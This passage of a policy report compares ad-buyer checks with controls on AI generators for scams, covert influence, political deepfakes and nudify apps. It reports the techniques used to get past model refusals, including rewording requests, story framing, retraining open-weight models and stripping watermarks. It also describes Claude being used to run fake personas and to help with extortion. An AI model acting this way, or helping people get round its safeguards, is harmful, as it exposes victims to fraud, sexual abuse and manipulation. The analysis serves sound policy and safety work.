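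The criminal cases will not settle the question soon. The Bucharest Court of Appeal excluded much of the evidence against Georgescu in March 2026 because investigators had obtained it unlawfully (Brussels Signal, *Romanian court says evidence against Georgescu ‘obtained unlawfully’*, 2026). The charges prosecutors brought against him in February 2025 did not concern the TikTok campaign anyway.

TikTok had the only record that could have exposed Peșchir's gifts before the vote. It processed every gift, and prosecutors could later value them to the cent. Suppose a rule had made the platform identify anyone who gives, say, $10,000 a month, and publish large gifts to political creators during a campaign. TikTok would have had to check only one man, Peșchir. Using AI to make more videos would not weaken such a rule. Donors could still get under the limit by splitting the money among many accounts,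 though, and the law would need a workable definition of a political creator. TikTok's ban on political ads did not help, because these sponsors weren't buying ads. EPDE's *The inauthentic network industry on TikTok* (2025) found disguised and coordinated political promotion flourishing under the same ban in the 2025 rerun.

### What paid creators have to disclose

US federal election law mostly does not regulate creators, because the FEC excluded most payments to influencers from its disclaimer rule. Campaigns must report their spending, but if a campaign hires creators through an agency, its report usually names only the agency. The FTC expects creators to disclose payment for endorsements, but its rules cover commercial products, not candidates.

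Since 2024, California has required paid posts about candidates and ballot measures to include a statement of who paid. The Texas Ethics Commission adopted a disclosure rule for paid influencers that same year.

The federal gap drew public debate in August 2025, when Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED on the Chorus Creator Incubator Program. It offered Democratic-leaning creators up to $8,000 a month, with money from the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. According to Lorenz, the contract restricted creators from revealing who funded the programme. Chorus and several participants objected that it offered training and support and did not dictate what creators said. A disclosure rule about paid posts would miss a sponsor who pays a monthly stipend to people who already agree with it.

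A foreign sponsor can do the same through a shell company. In September 2024 the US Justice Department charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with secretly sending nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that hired well-known American commentators. The company's roughly 2,000 videos had about 16 million views on YouTube. The sponsor paid around 60 cents a view, far more than an ad would cost, presumably for the commentators' credibility. The commentators said they had not known about the Russian money. AI labeling rules would not have applied to the videos, because real people made them.

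The EU's political advertising regulation legally closes much of the gap. It covers political messages that someone is paid to prepare, promote or spread by any means, so a creator who takes a party's money for a post has to label it and identify the sponsor. It does not cover unpaid opinions. Compliance is the weak point. In a 2024 check of 576 influencers, the European Commission and national authorities found that 97% posted commercial content but only one in five consistently disclosed it. Those posts mostly advertised ordinary products, where creators had little reason to hide the sponsor.

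Romania already had rules on labelling election ads in 2024. Requiring only creators to name the sponsor would have revealed little about who paid for posts arranged through the marketplace FameUp, because the creators could not see where the money came from. A rule requiring the marketplace to name the sponsor would work better, since the marketplace took the orders and made the payments, and it deals with one sponsor even when AI writes many scripts.

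### What fake accounts and likes cost

Fake accounts are cheap. To open one, a seller usually needs a phone number that can receive a verification code, and many websites rent out such numbers. Researchers at the University of Cambridge tracked the rental prices for their Online Trust and Safety Index, launched in December 2025. A verification cost about $0.26 on average in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. It cost $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, which suggests that tighter SIM card controls raise the price, though other differences between the countries may contribute.

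Verifying 25,000 accounts at the US price would cost $6,500, about 2% of what prosecutors say Peșchir gave away. The operator would also have to pay for internet addresses, software and the work of making the accounts look like real people use them. AI reduces the last of these costs, because it can write each account's posts and replies and generate its profile picture.

Likes and comments are also cheap. In 2019 NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Latvia, paid sellers €300 for 3,530 comments, 25,750 likes, 20,000 views and 5,100 followers. About four in five of these were still online four weeks later. Buying them did not guarantee that the recommendation algorithm would show the posts to real people.

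Sellers of fake followers only occasionally face enforcement. In 2019 the FTC reached a $2.5 million settlement with the owner of Devumi, a company that sold them. Since October 2024 an FTC rule has banned buying or selling fake followers and views to exaggerate someone's influence for commercial purposes. The rule may not cover a campaign that buys fake followers for a candidate, because the purpose is political.

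Police can do more damage by targeting suppliers of phone numbers. In October 2025 Europol announced that officers in Latvia and other countries had shut down a service that ran 1,200 devices holding 40,000 active SIM cards. Its customers had used it to open more than 49 million accounts. The Cambridge prices suggest that many other sellers remained.

### Scams that never buy an ad

Meta estimated in a December 2024 presentation that its platforms had 22 billion "organic" scam attempts a day, meaning attempts that involve no ad, according to Reuters articles reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes page. Its users also saw an estimated 15 billion higher-risk scam ads a day, so ads made up about 41% of the combined 37 billion.

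That percentage is only a rough guide to what controls on ads could prevent. The organic count combines fake classified ads on Marketplace, hoax dating profiles and people selling false cures in cancer groups, and the paid count leaves out scam ads without clear signs of fraud. Some exposures may also do far more harm than others, since a message that seems to come from a friend is probably more dangerous than a banner that a user scrolls past.

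In October 2024 a hacker took over the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force and used it to praise a cryptocurrency scheme. Mike Lavery, a former army officer who had worked with the recruiter, invested and lost C$40,000 because he thought he was talking to a trusted friend. At least four other military colleagues lost money. The recruiter estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports during the month or so that the account stayed online. The fraudster didn't need to buy an ad, so there was no buyer for Meta to verify.

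A hacker who takes over an account to commit fraud can have a chatbot imitate its owner in hundreds of conversations at once. Because the hacker doesn't pay the platform for these conversations, the only financial controls that still apply are those on the victim's payment.

Meta's safety staff estimated in May 2025 that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States. A British regulator linked Meta's platforms to 54% of payment-scam losses in 2023. Neither figure separates scams run through ads from those run through messages.

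### The audience for AI-run covert campaigns

AI companies have mostly reported small audiences for the influence campaigns that used their tools. In June 2025 OpenAI described a campaign, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write German posts about that year's federal election. Its Telegram channel had 1,755 subscribers and its X account about 27,000 followers. Ben Nimmo, who led the investigations, told NPR that for such operations "better tools don't necessarily mean better outcomes". In February 2026 OpenAI reported on a user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose notes described hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI matched some of the plans to real posts, but those drew little engagement.

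Anthropic reported a more automated case in April 2025. A commercial operator had used Anthropic's model Claude to run more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X for several clients, and the model decided when each persona should like, share or comment. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but no post went viral. The clients paid the operator, not Facebook or X, so the platforms had no payment to refuse.

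Meta said in its report for the first quarter of 2025 that it had removed 658 Facebook accounts, 14 pages and two Instagram accounts that posed as locals in Romania and commented on politicians' and news outlets' posts. About 18,300 accounts followed the pages. The operators had spent about $177,000 on ads, nearly $10 per follower, although the ads must have reached many people who never followed a page. The operators evidently thought it worthwhile to buy reach even though they had hundreds of fake accounts.

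These threat reports cover only campaigns that somebody caught, so they tend to miss the ones with the most convincing accounts. An AI company can see what users do with its own model, but it has no logs from an open-weight model running on a private computer.

In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Science, January 2026), Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues argue that the small audiences of past campaigns are a poor guide to future reach. They expect teams of AI agents to keep stable identities, remember earlier conversations, join real communities and adjust their messages to what works. Old botnets were easy to find because they repeated the same text. Agents that write different things and argue with one another would be harder to detect, and one person could run thousands of them.

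An experiment on Reddit lends this some support. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a debate forum over several months, then disclosed it in 2025. By their account, the comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones did, and no user suggested that AI had written them. The researchers gave up plans to publish after an outcry over the lack of consent. The forum suited the experiment unusually well because its members post their opinions and ask others to change them, while elsewhere an agent has to find willing readers.

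The argument that distribution is the bottleneck is therefore weaker now for small communities, where a good comment needs no budget to reach people. It is stronger for mass audiences, since none of the campaigns in these reports reached millions of people through AI-run accounts alone. Limits on new accounts and stronger identity checks would address AI-run accounts directly, but they would affect every anonymous user, not just people who buy ads.

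### Ads inside chat assistants

Chat assistants are a newer place to buy reach. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from the answers, and not show them next to conversations about sensitive subjects such as health, mental health or politics. Google started showing ads in its AI search summaries in 2024. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of ads.

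Rules that keep ads out of conversations about subjects such as politics and health do more against political misuse than against fraud. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to invest a pension has raised neither subject, but is the kind of customer a fake investment platform wants. Preventing fraud there depends on whether the company selling the ads verifies the buyer and, for financial products, checks the buyer's licence. Google's AI summaries draw on the same ad campaigns as its ordinary search results, so its existing checks carry over. A company new to selling ads has to build such checks.

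Ads in assistant conversations will be harder for outsiders to monitor because users see them in private, where nobody can add a warning underneath and journalists can't easily reproduce the circumstances. A public ad library would help, but only the largest services in the EU have to keep one. If the assistant writes the sales pitch, the company may also lose Section 230 protection under the reasoning in the Bouck case, which gives the company a legal reason to keep ads and answers separate.

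Misusers can also try to reach chatbot users without paying the chatbot company. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently in part so that AI systems would pick them up. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of its tests. A later study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found disinformation in only about 5% of answers, mostly on subjects that few reliable sources covered. NewsGuard had chosen questions about claims the network was pushing, so its figure is less representative of ordinary use. Neither study measured how many people read such answers.

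### How much of each misuse depends on payment

The estimates below are about payment for reach, not the money that victims or customers pay the misuser. Only the nudify figure comes from direct traffic data.

| Misuse | Rough share of the audience that depends on ads | What nobody has measured |
|---|---|---|
| Investment and impersonation scams | About 40% of scam exposures on Meta's platforms | Losses that began with an ad, as opposed to a message or call |
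| Deceptive political ads in the United States | Probably more than half | Total views of unpaid deepfakes |
| Nudify apps | About 3% of visits to the ten busiest sites | Paying customers who came through an ad |
| Covert influence campaigns | Unknown | Views from ads, paid creators and unpaid posts in the same campaign |

The 40% figure for scams covers all types of fraud. The share for investment scams is probably higher, because their affiliates depend on ads to find strangers with savings, while romance scams can start with a free message.

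For political ads, the estimate is based on spending. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project had counted $137 million spent on AI-made ads. Even at ten cents a showing, that would buy about 1.4 billion showings, and unpaid deepfakes would need as many views to match it. However, many of those ads were not deceptive, and a single unpaid video can spread widely once newspapers report on it.

Romania shows how widely estimates of paid reach could vary for covert campaigns. The 130 influencers' videos had 2.4 million views, about 0.3% of the 782 million that EDMO recorded for the hashtag #calingeorgescu between September and December 2024. This comparison suggests that paid posts mattered little, but it may understate their role because the hashtag total includes repeat views, critics and people who watched after the vote. It also doesn't show how many people found Georgescu through creators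 hoping for Peșchir's gifts.

The figure for scams would be the easiest to improve. Banks already question customers who ask for their money back, and they could record whether the first contact was an ad, a post, a message or a call. Platforms could then check the answer against their records, at least when the victim still has the link.

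## What controls on generators can and cannot add

Controls on ads do nothing when a teenager makes a fake nude of a classmate and sends it to friends. They do little about nudify sites either, since the ten busiest get only about 3% of their visits from ads. Supporters of rules for generators want the law to apply before the image exists.

### The case for duties on makers

In *Combatting deepfakes*, Miotti and Wasil (2024), both of the campaign group ControlAI, argue that the supply chain is narrowest at the top. A handful of companies build powerful image models and a few large ones rent out computing power, while billions of people could use the models to make a deepfake. Their proposal would make developers liable for negligence unless they took reasonable steps, including training models to refuse requests for deepfakes, showing that users cannot easily get round the refusals, and keeping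 illegal material out of the training data. Companies that offer models or rent out computing power would have to watch for misuse and cut off the people responsible, much as banks must check their customers. Miotti and Wasil cite the precedent of GPS chips, which manufacturers must design to stop working above certain speeds so that nobody can use them in weapons.

ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) cites polling in which 86% of people in the UK supported a ban on deepfakes and 5% opposed one, but that support is weak evidence about which companies should enforce a ban.

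*Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion through existing American law on dangerous products. Suing the people who make sexual deepfakes rarely works, because they are hard to identify and often have no money, and Section 230 protects the platforms that host the images. The companies that build the generators have money, can foresee the harm and can redesign the product. The paper proposes a design in which users could make sexual images from a text description but not from a photo of an identifiable person, and anyone who made a sexual deepfake would leave a trace.

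Courts could apply this theory without a new statute, but victims would face several obstacles. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, they usually compensate emotional harm only when it follows a physical injury, and the developer will blame whoever typed the request. The theory fits political deepfakes even less well, because harm to democracy has no individual victim to whom a developer owes a duty. Gordon-Tapiero and her co-authors expect safeguards against sexual images to help indirectly with political deepfakes. Their reasons for dismissing platform liability apply better to ordinary posts than to ads, where courts have let several claims against Meta go ahead.

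A product is defective under their theory if it lacks a safety measure that would be worth its cost. Suppose a filter costs a developer $2 million a year and blocks 100 people who each want to make a deepfake that would do $150,000 of harm. If all 100 give up, the filter prevents $15 million of harm, and a generator without it is defective. If 90 of them switch to an open-weight model, the filter prevents only $1.5 million of harm, less than it costs, and a generator without it is not defective. The case for duties on developers therefore depends heavily on how many people would switch.

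### Grok

The Grok episode suggests that many people would not bother. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature that altered photos of real people on request, including by removing their clothes, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

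The group based its estimate on a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had made, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It used AI to help classify the sample and judged 65% of the images to be sexualised. The New York Times (2026) more cautiously estimated that 1.8 million posts contained sexualised images of women. Both estimates count sexualised images, a wider category than nudes. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

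Open-weight models that could make such pictures had been free to download for more than three years. Grok made the pictures much easier to produce, because a user could type one request about somebody's photo and see the result on X. Refusals that work in a popular product therefore prevent a lot of misuse, even though determined people can still use open-weight models.

The episode shows a limit of regulating paid distribution. Nobody bought an ad, so X had no ad buyer to check and no ad to review. The company that made the images also spread them, and it eventually acted by restricting the generator. On 9 January it limited the feature to paying users, which tied requests to people who had paid, and on 14 January it added technical limits on undressing people. These steps were incomplete, since IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*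 (2026) reported in June that such images were still on Grok's platform.

Some distribution rules, such as the DSA's duty to assess and reduce risks, also cover posts that nobody paid to promote. Vergnolle argues that this duty should have helped prevent the scandal, and asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or needs to enforce the ones it has. In the UK, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms in September that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against the spread of illegal intimate images.

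It was also unusually clear whom victims could hold responsible. Louk (2026), in *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges*, points out that tracing a deepfake to the tool that made it is normally very hard, but X published Grok's images itself. Louk is a deputy city attorney in San Francisco, whose office has sued nudify sites that are much harder to find. In March 2026 a Dutch court ordered X and Grok to stop producing non-consensual sexualised images.

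### Refusals and checks on users

People can often get round a refusal by rewording the request or putting it in a story. Louk cites 2024 data in which about one attempt in five succeeded. If each attempt were independent, at least one of five attempts would succeed 67% of the time. Newer models may resist better, but Köver notes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026) that users could still get round the blocks that OpenAI and Google put on nude images in 2026.

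A company that runs its own model can see those five attempts and close the account. Closing it deters more if opening a new one requires a verified identity, because the account is then harder to replace, as with banned ad accounts. Monitoring also catches misuse that no ad platform would see. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and then demand money. Claude's refusals had not prevented this, but Anthropic found the accounts and banned them.

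None of these controls work on a model that someone has downloaded, because the developer can't see the requests and the user can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Louk traces much of the nudify trade to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image model from 2022 whose training data included sexual images. Variants on Civitai that imitate real people have since been downloaded about 15 million times. When Civitai banned such models under pressure from payment firms, people uploaded more than 5,000 of them to another site, Hugging Face.

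Miotti and Wasil's checks on companies that rent out computing power would catch some large operations, such as a nudify site with a million visitors a month, but would miss someone who makes pictures on a gaming computer at home. Louk suggests that developers build a way to disable models into them before release, but concedes that people have bypassed the safeguards tried so far.

A developer that releases an open-weight model can prevent misuse only before the release, while an ad platform can act on each new purchase and so correct a mistake the next day. This is a strong practical reason to prefer controls on ads where ads are involved, and to test a model carefully before releasing it.

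### The EU's ban on nudify apps

The EU has gone further than regulating makers by banning some tools. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has prohibited systems that generate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in a sexual act, without explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material (European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026)). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

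Köver explains that the ban covers general chatbots such as Grok as well as dedicated nudify apps. Providers can still offer a generator in the EU if it has adequate safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. The ban therefore partly requires providers to build in refusals.

The rules also treat anyone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model as the developer of a new system, and hold them liable for it. The civil-society group AlgorithmWatch had warned that making the original developers liable for every conceivable misuse would stifle open research and leave the market to a few large companies. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues accept a similar division of responsibility, and suggest that a developer could meet its duty with a licence that forbids removing the safeguards. Both approaches are fair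 to developers, but they shift liability to people who are much harder to find.

Alexios Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz tested the EU's ban on AI nudifiers on the morning it took effect. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites still opened in Germany and Italy. The testers uploaded an AI-generated picture of a nonexistent person to ten sites. None refused the picture because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude image for free. The sites mostly relied on a tick-box where users confirmed that they had consent. At least two sent the picture to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

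The test does not show that the sites broke the law, because an invented person is not identifiable. The testers therefore want either full access to how the sites process photos or legal protection for tests with real, donated photos. One day is also too short to judge a ban. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that the only site that seemed to be down was governed by Estonian law, which suggests that operators inside the EU face more risk. Even a ban that worked perfectly would cover only a sixth of the traffic, since 6.3 million of the sites' 38 million visits in October came from the EU.

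San Francisco's experience is more encouraging. Its city attorney sued 16 nudify sites in August 2024, and Louk reports that most are no longer accessible and that two agreed to close permanently. But the trade continued on other sites, and free open-weight models and online instructions make new ones easy to set up.

The authorities will probably have to enforce the ban through the companies that bring these sites their customers. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudify tools. Mantzarlis and Shultz found the sites using services from Cloudflare and Google, and found ads on Meta for the platform behind one of them. A ban helps here because a company that refuses to serve a nudify site no longer has to argue about whether the site is legal.

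In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to deepfake pornography. In 22 cases they found a "gateway" page, which put the politician's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudify tool. They propose that the law require app stores, payment firms, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve, and search engines to remove any site the authorities have seized. They also want the ban to cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models.

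### The case for acting on use and harm

*The Deepfake Challenge*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, summarises the opposite view, held by Dean Ball, who wrote for the centre. Ball objects to laws that require developers and platforms to prevent deceptive AI content in advance. He argues that nobody knows whether they can do this, so the laws create an illusion of safety while burdening lawful companies. He would instead punish people who spread specified kinds of harmful content. Punishing them responds to harm that has already happened and does not lock in today's technology.

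The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California can protect against defamatory deepfakes without chilling speech* (2026) applies similar reasoning to platforms. It opposes a state bill that would give large platforms 48 hours to remove an unauthorised imitation of a person or explain in writing why it stays up. It argues that penalties of up to $50,000 a day would lead platforms to remove most of what users reported, including satire. It favours pursuing the individuals who post defamatory deepfakes instead.

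Supporters of duties on makers can answer that punishing individuals requires evidence against them, and even a successful case comes after the damage. Louk describes a New Jersey teenager whose classmate used the nudify site Clothoff to make fake nudes of her in 2023. She knew who had done it, which most victims never learn, but no criminal charges followed because the school's evidence was unusable and the suspect and witnesses would not cooperate. She sued the classmate, and in October 2025 she also sued the company that allegedly runs Clothoff.

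Her second lawsuit also supports the best reply from Ball's side, that a duty on makers would bind OpenAI and Google, which already block such requests, far more reliably than it would bind Clothoff. Clothoff's alleged operator is registered in the British Virgin Islands and, according to her complaint, works through people in Belarus who use false names. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues respond that a law need not stop everyone, because small obstacles would deter most casual users, especially teenagers, and removing safeguards takes some skill. But nudify sites remove the safeguards for their customers, so this response is much stronger if the sites are also hard to reach.

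Controls on ad buyers avoid part of this dispute. They impose a duty in advance, which Ball generally dislikes, but companies already know how to check a buyer. These controls also act before a victim sees the ad, so they don't depend on a court being able to reach the fraudster.

### Which control suits which misuse

| Misuse | Does someone pay for reach? | Most useful distribution control | Most useful generator control |
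|---|---|---|---|
| Scam ads | Yes | Identity and licence checks, with liability for the platform | Refusing to imitate public figures; marks that ad review can read |
| Deceptive political ads | Usually, though some are free posts | Naming the payer; ad libraries | Automatic marks that do not depend on the sponsor |
| Nudify images | Rarely | Cutting off payments, app stores and search results | Refusing to undress people in photos; a ban on the tool |
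| Private harassment | No | Removal after a report, if the image is on a platform | Refusals, and records of who made the image |
| Covert influence | Sometimes | Checks on ad buyers and on who pays creators; limits on new accounts | Monitoring by the AI company |
| Technical help for crime | No | None | Refusals, user checks and monitoring |

Controls on generators are weakest in the first two rows, because a fraudster or a campaign has money and a reason to look for another tool. A refusal to imitate a prime minister delays a scam group by perhaps an afternoon. In the last row, AI companies' own controls are almost the only safeguard apart from ordinary policing and computer security, because someone who asks a chatbot for help with a break-in doesn't need to reach an audience.

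Open-weight models weaken controls on generators more for some kinds of misuse than for others. Free models can already make fake nudes and scam videos that are good enough to use. More capable models give more useful help with difficult crimes, so refusals by the companies with the best models can delay that misuse until open-weight models catch up. A rule for generators could therefore concentrate on dangerous technical abilities and on turning photos of real people into sexual images, where controls on ads are weakest.

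### Reading a mark in ad review

Watermarks and origin records are the generator controls most useful to an ad platform. A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a pattern that the generator hides in an image, sound or video and that software can detect later. An origin record is a note attached to a file that identifies the tool that made it. OpenAI attaches one to its images. The EU has required AI companies to add machine-readable marks since 2 August 2026 (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*). Systems already on the market had until 2 December (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*).

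When a buyer uploads an ad, the platform could check it for a mark left by an AI generator and add the AI label itself. The platform would then no longer have to rely on the buyer's answer, and that reliance is the main weakness of AI labels on political ads. If the buyer had declared that the ad contained no AI, the false statement by a named payer would also give the platform a simple reason to refuse the ad.

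A mark identifying an ad as AI-generated is weak evidence that the ad is a scam, because honest advertisers use AI too. Suppose that 20,000 of a million ads are scams, and that 12,000 of the scams and 300,000 of the honest ads carry a mark. Then about 4% of the marked ads are scams, compared with 2% of all ads. The mark becomes useful when combined with other signs, such as a politician's face, an investment offer and a new account.

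The absence of a mark proves even less. People can strip an origin record from a file or take a screenshot, which doesn't include the record. Louk reports that researchers at the University of Waterloo built a tool that defeated seven leading watermarking methods without knowing how they worked. Seven of the 20 nudify apps in one survey watermarked their pictures but removed the mark for customers on the most expensive plan. Someone running an open-weight model can switch the marking off, even if the law required its developer to include it.

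Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues also describe a stronger watermark that identifies the user who made the content. In the illustrative scam campaign, 4,000 versions of an ad ran through 20 ad accounts. If every version carried the same user's mark, a platform that caught one account could close the other 19 at once, and the generator company could close the user's account too. This would make free generation riskier for a fraudster, because each new version would add another link to the same person.

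Marks that can be linked to users would also make it easier to identify a government critic who uses AI to make a satirical video. A generator company could reduce that danger by keeping the key that links marks to users to itself and telling ad platforms only whether two ads were made by the same user. A government could still order the company to hand over the key, as it could order an ad platform to name an ad's buyer.

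There seems to be no published figure for the share of AI-made ads that carry a machine-readable mark. The Wesleyan Media Project's 27% figure is for political ads with a label that viewers could see. Researchers could run detection software on copies from Europe's ad libraries, but a platform may strip origin records when it compresses a file, so a low figure would not show whether the buyer or the platform had removed them. Only the platform sees the file as the buyer uploaded it, so regulators would have to require platforms to count the marks at upload.
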